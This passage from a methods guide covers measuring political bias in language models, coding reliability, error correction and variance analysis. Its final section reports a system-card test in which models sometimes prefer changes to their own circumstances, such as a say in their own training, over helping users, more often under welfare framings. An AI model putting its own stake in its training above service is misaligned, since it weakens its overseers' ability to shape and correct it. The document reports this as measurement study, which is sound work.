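OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason. One-sided coverage counts as bias only if the user didn't ask for one side. Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower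 than its earlier ones, and gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o.

None of the five kinds records whether an answer leans left or right, so a low score can't directly confirm or refute the *Post*'s finding. However, OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. It also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

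Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) grades answers in pairs. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The Claude models ran with Claude.ai's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so differences in score may reflect the system prompt as well as the model.

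A model can score well on even-handedness with two one-sided essays if they are equally good. Anthropic therefore reports separately how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent, which Anthropic corrected from 28 percent after publication. A third measure is the refusal rate, which ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4.

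The next table applies the three published schemes to invented answers about the death penalty.

| Answer | *The Washington Post* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question, the model gives only reasons against | Only left | One-sided coverage | No opposing view; even-handedness depends on the paired answer |
| Asked for an essay on each side, it writes two equally good ones | One only left, one only right | No bias, because the user asked for one side each time | Even-handed |
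| "I oppose it, though supporters say it deters murder" | Both | Opinion presented as the model's own | Opposing view acknowledged |
| "I don't discuss the death penalty" | No matching category | Refusal, unless there is a valid reason | Refusal |

In the third answer, the model openly takes a side, but only OpenAI's scheme treats that as bias. The differences between the schemes also explain how Claude could give only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers in the *Post*'s test and still score about 95 percent in Anthropic's, although the model versions and questions differed too. Anthropic warns that other measures of political bias might show quite different results.

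Researchers can also ask users to judge the slant of answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning. This method measures how people perceive the answers, which matters for trust, but users may disagree about what counts as neutral.

Graders can apply the same codebook differently. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded, the two graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this gap to cases such as an answer that called an issue complex but never engaged with the request. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair containing such an answer as even-handed, while Claude did not. A boundary rule requiring both answers in a pair to give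 at least one specific argument could have settled these cases.

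## Measuring the reliability of the coding

A profile is a count of codes, and the counts don't show whether another coder would have assigned the same codes. To find out, researchers have at least two coders code the same answers independently and then measure how much they agree.

### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which both coders gave the same code. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. If two coders chose between two codes by tossing coins, they would agree about half the time.

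Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if they assigned codes to answers at random, with each coder using each code as often as they actually did. As with Fleiss's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

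alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all coders' pooled labels would differ. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing codes. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a three-point scale of strength, 1 against 3 counts more than 1 against 2.

By convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 counts as reliable, one between 0.67 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower as unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) credits these thresholds to the content-analysis scholar Klaus Krippendorff. The cutoffs are not sharp, since an alpha of 0.79 indicates nearly the same reliability as one of 0.80.

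### Why rare codes lower kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders read 100 answers about compulsory voting and mark whether each one takes a side.

| | Coder B: takes a side | Coder B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: takes a side** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Coder A: does not** | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers. But two coders who each marked a random 12 percent of answers as taking a side would agree 79 percent of the time, mostly because both would usually choose the common code:

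chance agreement = 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789

kappa = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.62

For alpha, the 200 labels include 24 for taking a side and 176 for not doing so:

expected disagreement = 2 × 24 × 176 / (200 × 199) = 0.212

alpha = 1 − 0.08 / 0.212 = 0.62

If the two codes had been equally common, with the coders agreeing on 46 answers for each code and splitting on 8, the same 92 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. The lower value reflects a real problem, because the coders often disagreed on the answers that matter most in a study of when models take sides. Of the 16 answers that at least one coder marked as taking a side, both coders marked only 8.

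Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern in real texts. The three independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the four studies where under 14 percent of labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85 percent of texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. They agreed on 90 percent of texts when coding for commercial issues and 88 percent when coding for fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.37 for commercial issues and 0.73 for fiscal policy. The low alphas may be due to the rarity of positive labels, but the coders' lack of training or a pilot round may also have contributed.

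Alpha is also sensitive to single labels when a code is rare. If coder B changed one of the 8 shared "takes a side" codes, agreement would fall by one point, to 91 percent, but alpha would fall from 0.62 to 0.56.

A coder who gives every answer the same code can reach high agreement with another coder without distinguishing between the answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked six models 20 times which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose plan A every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with it in 75 percent of cases, for a kappa of exactly 0. The average kappa across all six models was 0.026, despite 58.7 percent agreement. That average is little evidence about coding in general, because kappa measures whether coders pick out the same texts from a set, and every judgement here concerned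 the same two plans.

If both coders give every answer the same code, chance agreement is 1 and kappa becomes zero divided by zero. This happened with one code in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations that compared a model coder with a human one. The study also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two codes is twice the observed agreement minus 1. In the worked case it would be 0.84. This measure avoids the penalty for rare codes by treating both codes as equally common, so it also hides disagreement about the rare one. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

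### Repeating a code does not make it right

Running a model coder several times on the same answer shows how much its codes vary by chance, but it won't reveal a mistake the coder makes every time. Variation between several answers to the same question is a separate matter.

Marston and colleagues tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Each configuration picked the speaker's main unmet need from nine categories, seven times per interview. Two experienced people had coded the interviews first. Their agreement had an alpha of 0.938, and a third person settled their disagreements. Compared with the final human codes, 32 configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80. These 32 gave each interview the same code in all seven runs, but the 14 that the researchers examined more closely matched the human codes in only 82 to 93 percent of cases.

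The models' errors followed patterns. Some models coded interviews that mentioned children as being about education, even when schooling was unrelated to the speaker's problem. When someone had been refused medical care because of discrimination, several models tended to code the need as medical care. No model was consistently good at using "other" for needs outside the list. A model coding attitudes could likewise treat every mention of civic duty as support for compulsory voting, or code an off-topic answer as the nearest attitude.

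The coder's settings also affected reliability. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before choosing a code raised its alpha from 0.651 to 0.838, so a study should record the coder's version and settings as carefully as those of the model it is profiling. The benchmark is somewhat limited as evidence because the researchers work partly for KoboToolbox, which has built AI coding into its own software, and because Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the interviews and was one of the models tested.

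### Errors that several coders share

A majority vote among several model coders removes an error only if most of them don't make it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, which is similar to deciding whether an answer supports a proposition. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

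All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of coders, where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent coders, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model, and even unanimous votes were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall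 relative to independent coders.

Many models mistake sarcasm for sincerity, which can reverse the code for an attitude. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduces ContentBench, a test in which 59 low-cost models sorted 1,000 invented social media posts about research. The best models agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99 percent of the time. But on the half of the test with equal numbers of each category, the average model recognised only 52 percent of sarcastic criticism, compared with at least 93 percent for every other category. One post praised a trial for a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test as "exactly the kind of robust, scalable impact we need." Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm, and the other 48 coded the post as genuine praise. A majority vote would therefore have miscoded a post that one of the better models alone would probably have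 coded correctly.

The 97 to 99 percent figure needs careful reading because the reference labels also came from models. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked the results himself. This filter removes many borderline posts, and a mistake that all three models made would count as correct unless Haman noticed it.

Using a coder from a different company than the profiled model may not avoid shared errors. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested a version of this with survey answers written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's ratings of these answers had about a quarter of the error variance of ratings from a separate method, which compared each text numerically with a sample answer for every scale point. Claude's errors also leaned in one direction. The variance was almost as low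 when GPT-4o rated Claude's text, so the effect wasn't specific to a model rating its own writing.

On 69 test answers, Claude and GPT-4o chose the intended rating 87 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 67 percent for the numerical method. Low error variance isn't a fault in itself, but the lean in the errors is more worrying because errors in one direction don't cancel out in an average.

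Coders can also agree because they have the same political slant. *Embracing Dialectic Intersubjectivity* (2025) used six versions of GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of Fox News and MSNBC transcripts about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Versions with partisan personas agreed more with versions from their own party than with those from the other, and their bias was stronger on material that suited their politics. High agreement between two coders from the same party may therefore partly reflect their shared politics. The same could be true of human coders, so it is worth recruiting people with different political views.

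Even a nonpolitical role can matter. In one of Camuffo and colleagues' tests, changing the coder's role from startup founder to environmental activist shifted its choice between the two business plans by 85 percentage points. A role has more room to influence a prediction about which business will succeed than the application of a codebook. But a coding prompt rarely needs a role, and any role it includes should be neutral and the same for every answer.

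### When people disagree too

Low agreement between a model and a human coder may be due to the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models code political texts that they had also coded themselves. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with people. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between those same models and people. Disagreement among the models was also concentrated on the texts that divided the human coders.

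For one of the least reliable tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models came close to that level, but two smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. The researchers conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when people and models differ.

The human benchmark was probably low, since trained coders who had worked through a pilot would likely have agreed more. People and models could also find the same texts difficult but make different mistakes on them. The results still support holding a model coder to the level of agreement that careful people reach with each other under the same codebook, rather than to perfect agreement.

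Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from those caused by the model. They have extra people code a sample and compare their error rate, h, with the model's error rate, m:

errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

If people are wrong on 20 percent of texts and the model on 30 percent, the method attributes 12 points of the model's error rate to the task and the other 18 to the model itself. On four sets of educational texts, Xu and colleagues found that replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced the error attributed to the model but left the error attributed to the task almost unchanged. Better prompts had a similar effect.

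The formula partly guarantees this result. If the model's error rate fell from 30 to 20 percent, the task's part would fall only from 12 to 10 points, while the model's part would fall from 18 to 10. So even when a model makes only as many errors as people do, the formula attributes half of its errors to the model. The method also doesn't account for whether people and the model were wrong about the same texts. Reading the texts that both got wrong is a more direct way to find out whether a rule is unclear.

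Some answers will remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest accounting for these by reporting a range instead of forcing them into a code. If 250 of 1,000 answers clearly support compulsory voting and another 100 could reasonably be read either way, the reported level of support is 25 to 35 percent. They use disagreement among models to find answers that are likely to be ambiguous, and also check a random subset by hand, which is essential because models that share an error won't disagree about it.

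### Checking the coder in each condition

Coders who know which model or condition an answer came from may code what they expect to see. Camuffo and colleagues found that a model's choice between plans moved by 12 to 13 points when an added sentence said that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk, instead of an unknown person, backed one of them. The name of a well-known AI company could have a similar effect on how an answer is coded.

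A researcher blinds the coders by removing model names, prompts and condition labels, then shuffling the answers from all conditions together. A model used as a coder should receive each answer in a fresh conversation. Blinding is never complete, because models have recognisable styles and a persona may mention its own job. Coders need to know about an assigned persona to decide whose view a sentence gives, so they can code the attitude first and see the persona only when they code the voice.

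People then code a random sample of answers from each condition, so that the sample represents all the answers there. At least two people should work independently and discuss disagreements only after recording their codes, because the original codes are needed to calculate agreement.

If a code is rare, the researcher can oversample answers that the model coder marked with it, but this changes the agreement figures. In the worked case, a sample with 50 answers that coder A marked as taking a side and 50 that A didn't would show 81 percent agreement instead of 92. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 12 and 88 percent, restores the original figure. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used a half-and-half sample to check a code that applied to 5.7 percent of its texts, and warns that the resulting kappas don't estimate agreement in the whole collection.

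The next table shows invented results for two conditions, the default assistant and a blunt nurse persona, with 200 human-coded answers each. The default assistant's balanced answers often begin with arguments for compulsory voting, and the model coder sometimes miscodes these answers as support.

| | Default assistant | Nurse persona |
|---|---|---|
| Support according to people and the model | 36 | 36 |
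| Support according to people only | 4 | 4 |
| Support according to the model only | 24 | 8 |
| Support according to neither | 136 | 152 |
| Agreement | 86% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.82 |

People found 20 percent support in both conditions, but the model found 30 percent in the default assistant's answers and 22 percent in the nurse's. A study that relied on the model would report that the persona reduced support by 8 points, although it had no effect. Combining the conditions would hide this error, because the overall agreement of 90 percent and kappa of 0.72 look acceptable.

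Researchers should therefore test whether the coder's errors differ between conditions. Here the coder wrongly marked 24 of 160 answers as support in one condition (15 percent) and 8 of 160 in the other (5 percent). The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 answers per condition, the standard error would be 6.6 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. A sample large enough to estimate overall agreement may be too small to detect a difference in errors that creates a false effect.

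The same comparison is worth making for each code, since a coder may recognise support reliably but confuse refusals with balance.

### Correcting a share

If the human-coded sample shows how often the model coder is wrong, the researcher can correct its totals. Sensitivity is the share of supportive answers that the model codes as support, and specificity is the share of other answers that it doesn't. For the default assistant, these are 36/40 = 0.90 and 136/160 = 0.85. The share coded as support combines correct codes with false ones:

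coded share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%

For the nurse persona, with a specificity of 0.95, the formula corrects 22 percent to the same 20 percent, which removes the false difference. This requires separate error rates for each condition. Using the average specificity of 0.90 for both would give 25 percent for the default assistant and 15 percent for the nurse, increasing the false difference from 8 points to 10.

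The formula also needs a reasonably accurate coder and a large enough sample. If the model coded 10 percent of answers as support, with the same sensitivity and specificity as for the default assistant, the estimate would be −7 percent. Negative estimates can occur because the error rates are estimates too. In the table, sensitivity depends on only 40 supportive answers per condition, so recoding one answer moves it by 2.5 percentage points.

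### Design-based supervised learning

Many studies need more than a corrected share, for example because they use the codes in a regression to estimate the effects of persona, wording and language together. Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues, corrects the individual codes before the analysis. It combines the model's codes for all answers with human codes for a random sample, drawn so that the researcher knows each answer's chance of selection.

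In a simple version, a code of 1 means support and 0 means anything else. Answers outside the human-coded sample keep the model's code. For the rest:

corrected code = model code + (human code − model code) / chance of selection

Suppose the default assistant gave 1,000 answers, the model coded 300 as support, and people coded a random 200, so each answer had a 0.2 chance of selection. In the sample, the model wrongly coded 24 answers as support and missed 4. Each error in the sample stands for about five among all 1,000 answers, so each false code of support becomes 1 − 5 = −4 and each missed one becomes 0 + 5 = 5. These values are meaningful only when added up. The corrections lower the total by 24 × 5 − 4 × 5 = 100, from 300 to 200, which again gives 20 percent.

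The researcher uses the corrected codes instead of the originals in the regression. The method assumes that the human codes are right. The model's errors can differ between conditions, because the human codes correct whatever errors occur.

The model's codes improve the estimate more when they are more accurate. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, hardly better than the 2.5 points from the 200 human codes alone. If the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

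### When the choice of coder changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding errors lead a study to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies using 18 models and several versions of the prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

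Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and small models did so for half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance were wrong nearly 70 percent of the time. High agreement between human coders didn't reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, so a high alpha among human coders doesn't show that a model coder is reliable.

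A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3 percent of those with a real effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The type of prompt explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so no style of prompt was reliably safer, though a different wording could still change an individual result.

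Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of reducing the risk. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the intended level, but it and a similar method increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Researchers have good reason to use these two methods when they report an unexpected political lean, but not when they want to rule one out, because they could miss a real lean.

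These figures assume that human labels are correct. Nakamura and colleagues dispute that assumption, so some of the 31 percent may be reasonable disagreement about ambiguous texts. The models are also at least about a year old. But if two coding prompts give opposite results on the same texts, at least one result is wrong, whether or not the human labels are correct.

It is safest to choose the coding model and prompt using pilot answers, record the choice before looking at the main results, and report every combination tried. Researchers can then recode a sample with other combinations and show how much the main comparison changes. When each text gets a single code, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompt wordings, two models and 20 runs of each combination. That is at least 120 codes per answer, which is feasible for a few hundred answers but excessive for a hundred thousand.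 Repeated runs can reproduce the same error, so it makes sense to cut the number of runs first and keep the different wordings and models.

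## Combining coded answers into a profile

After coding, a researcher may have thousands of labelled answers on each topic, spread unevenly over wordings and conversations. The percentage of supportive answers then depends on how often the researcher ran each condition. Two studies of the same model could produce different percentages only because one included more interviews. To avoid this, the researcher has to define what the percentage should describe before calculating it.

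### The target quantity

For one model in one speaker setting, the share of an attitude on a topic is:

share = Σ_c w_c × (1/V) × Σ_v p(c, v)

Here p(c, v) is the proportion of answers with that attitude for wording v in context c, V is the number of wordings, and w_c is the weight of context c, with all the weights adding up to 1. The formula averages over repeats first, then over wordings, then over contexts, so a wording with 200 answers counts no more than one with 50. Refusals and balanced answers stay in the denominator, so the shares of all the codes add up to 100 percent. If the coder makes known errors, the formula uses the corrected proportions.

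Take an invented model that supports compulsory voting in 20 percent of answers when asked plainly, 30 percent in an interview, 70 percent with a user who supports it and 10 percent with a user who opposes it. With equal weights, the result is:

(20 + 30 + 70 + 10) / 4 = 32.5%

With a weight of 0.7 for the plain question and 0.1 for each of the others, it is:

0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 25%

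The two figures describe different uses of the model, so neither is more correct. The 25 percent figure describes a service where most people ask without revealing a view. Someone worried about users who have already taken a side might give the supportive and opposed users half the weight each, which produces the 40 percent figure. Equal weights are common because they look neutral, but using them means assuming that a quarter of all conversations are interviews.

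A company with chat logs could estimate how often each context occurs. Most outside researchers can't, so they should state their weights and publish the four shares separately so that readers can apply their own weights. This average should exclude answers given under an assigned persona, because they belong to a different speaker.

### Splitting the variance

The next step is to find out what makes the answers differ. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each coded answer as a sum:

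answer = overall average + model + persona + context + wording + interactions + repeat sampling

Each term after the average is a deviation from it. An interaction is the difference between the combined effect of two features and the sum of their separate effects. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and the researcher can estimate how much each contributes.

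| Component | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models are more supportive than others in most conditions, so ranking them is informative |
| Persona | The assigned character largely determines the answer |
| Context | All the models shift together, for example towards the user's view |
| Wording | Some phrasings attract more support from every model, so the study needs many of them |
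| Model × context | The same context moves different models by different amounts or in different directions |
| Model × wording | A phrasing that raises one model's support lowers another's |
| Repeat sampling | The same prompt produces different answers, so a single answer is a poor guide |

In their study of personas with ADHD symptoms, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that the persona explained about 90 percent of the variance, while the choice of model explained only 0.3 percent for self-ratings and 2.6 percent for observer ratings. A ranking of models would have been nearly worthless. Repeat sampling accounts for a larger share of the variance in other work. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11 to 34 percent to it and warns that a single answer could reverse the rank of an erratic model such as Grok 4.1. Stated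 positions may vary less than creative writing, but in the worldview questionnaire described earlier, answers from the same model differed more than half as often as answers from two different models.

A large interaction between model and context causes the most trouble for rankings. Here is the invented model again, as model A, next to a model B whose answers don't vary with context.

| Support for compulsory voting | Asked plainly | Interview | Supportive user | Opposed user |
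|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Model B | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

In these eight figures, model A's answers follow its users' views and model B's don't. The model accounts for 2 percent of the variance, the context for 49 percent and the interaction between them for 49 percent. A ranking of the two models would be less useful because its order would depend on how the contexts are weighted. Model A is more supportive with equal weights, at 32.5 percent against 28, but model B is more supportive if the plain question gets most of the weight, at 28 percent against 25.

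*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to several instruments for measuring models' preferences. It also proposes a check that opinion studies could use. The researchers generated synthetic data with the same numbers of models, instruments and repeats as the real study, but gave each model one fixed set of preferences that every instrument measured. Any instrument effect that the analysis finds in this data is an artefact, and readers need to know its size to interpret a variance share from the real study.

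The components also depend on which conditions the researcher counts as versions of the same question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a multiple-choice knowledge test with four prompt wordings. The wordings and their interactions explained 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for prompts to 70 percent, but Messing excluded that wording because it changed the answer format. An opinion researcher faces the same decision with "Should voting be compulsory?" and "Write a speech on compulsory voting", which are better treated as two contexts than as two wordings.

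Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the uncertainty. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in 300 sampled combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. In the larger models, lowering the temperature reduced the variance that comes from a model's own probabilities under a fixed prompt, but increased the variance that comes from changing the prompt, and the total stayed roughly flat. At temperature zero, if a model gives "agree" and "disagree" nearly equal probability, a small change of wording can flip its answer.

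Language was among the strongest influences in that study, often moving a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to 10. These shifts rarely changed which persona was further left or more authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues therefore treat language mainly as a source of measurement error rather than as evidence that the models reason differently about politics in each language.

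### Answers are not respondents

A study that collects 50 answers to each of 20 wordings has 1,000 answers, but much less information than a poll of 1,000 people. The 50 answers to one wording show precisely how the model responds to that wording, but not how it would respond to a wording the study didn't include.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers to one wording are. It is the variance between wordings divided by the total variance. At 0, the wording makes no difference, and at 1 it determines the answer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for its effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

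design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of answers per wording. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average. With 50 answers per wording and a ρ of 0.5, it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 answers give an effective sample of 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. With the same correlation, other designs would give the following effective samples.

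| Wordings | Answers per wording | Total answers | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of wordings divided by ρ, so doubling the repeats adds almost nothing. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 100 wordings more than quadruples the effective sample size.

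A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, but correlations vary. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers held as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements held as much information as between one and two independent ones. A pilot on the researcher's own topics is a better guide than these figures, though a small pilot will estimate the correlation only roughly.

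Ignoring the clustering makes the margin of error far too small. If 25 percent of the 1,000 answers support compulsory voting, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 28 percent. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 25.5 raises it to 6.9 points, and the interval becomes 11 to 39 percent.

Researchers can calculate the wider interval directly from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how far answers in the same group deviate together from the overall average. When every wording has the same number of answers, the clustered standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the 20 wording averages divided by the square root of 20.

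The alternative is a bootstrap over wordings. A program draws 20 wordings at random from the 20 in the study, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers to each wording it draws, from every context, and recalculates the weighted share. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Drawing single answers instead of whole wordings would repeat the original mistake. The contexts don't need resampling, because the researcher chose them and fixed their weights.

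Twenty wordings are still rather few. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that both methods understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and lists corrections that help but cannot make up for the sample's lack of variety. In tests reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave intervals of the right width at all sample sizes. For most profiles, adding wordings is easier than choosing between corrections.

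More data can make a careless analysis worse. Messing simulated studies of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of model answers, with one model judge and one prompt replacing the human voters. The 95 percent intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78 percent of the time. The additional comparisons narrowed the interval around the average for that judge and prompt, which differed slightly from the average over all judges and prompts.

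To compare two models on the same wordings, the researcher should subtract one model's share from the other's for each wording and run the bootstrap on the 20 differences. A loaded phrase that raises support in both models widens each model's interval but hardly affects the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the usual design effect to such a comparison corrects in the wrong direction.

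Models aren't independent respondents either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied eight models with shared training data, so they reported which positions all the models took, whether the models shifted in the same direction, and how far each moved from its own baseline.

The overlap between models can be large, as it was for the nine model coders described earlier. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the calculation counts all agreement as redundancy, and five accurate models would agree on most packages even if they had nothing else in common. When models agree on an opinion, no correct answer explains the agreement, so a researcher can't tell how much of it comes from shared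 training. Writing "all eight models supported it" is safer than adding a significance test that assumes eight independent respondents.

### Flip rates and framings

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that measures two kinds of stability at once. The model had to choose between two situations. In one, Anthropic made a change the model had suggested in its interviews, such as giving it a say in its own training. In the other, Claude did something helpful or avoided a harm, at one of three levels of importance. Saving a user several hours of work counted as a minor case of helpfulness.

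Anthropic put each choice to each model 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. The flip rate is the share of answers that disagree with the model's majority answer for that choice. It was 8 percent for Mythos Preview, or two to three answers out of 30, and below 24 percent for every model. The highest possible flip rate is 50 percent, but a model that picked at random would score about 43 percent, because one option usually gets a few more answers by chance.

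Anthropic also changed the framing. In the neutral version, it only asked which situation the model would prefer. In another, it first said that the question came from its model welfare team, and in another it added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often three models chose the change to their circumstances over minor helpfulness.

| Model | Neutral | Welfare team | Note about training |
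|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, as given with the other framings | 59% | 91% | 83% |
| Mythos Preview, with the last two figures exchanged | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The card gives inconsistent figures for Mythos Preview. It first reports 83 percent for the welfare-team framing, but the next page reports 91 percent for what seems to be the same framing and 83 percent for the note about training. The two figures on the later page were probably swapped. Anthropic writes that the rate "rises" to 83 percent with the note, which is impossible if it starts at 91. It also writes that the other two models follow the same pattern, and their rates increase at each step. Finally, Anthropic states that the models ranked in the same order under every framing, but with the figures as given, Opus 4.6 would overtake Mythos Preview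 when the note is present, by 90 percent to 83. Swapping the two figures back resolves all of these conflicts, but Anthropic would have to confirm the error.

If the exchange is right, one sentence about the welfare team raised Mythos Preview's rate by 24 points, although rewording a question rarely changed its answer. The flip rate covers only the variations the researcher includes, so a low rate is not evidence that answers are stable under other framings.

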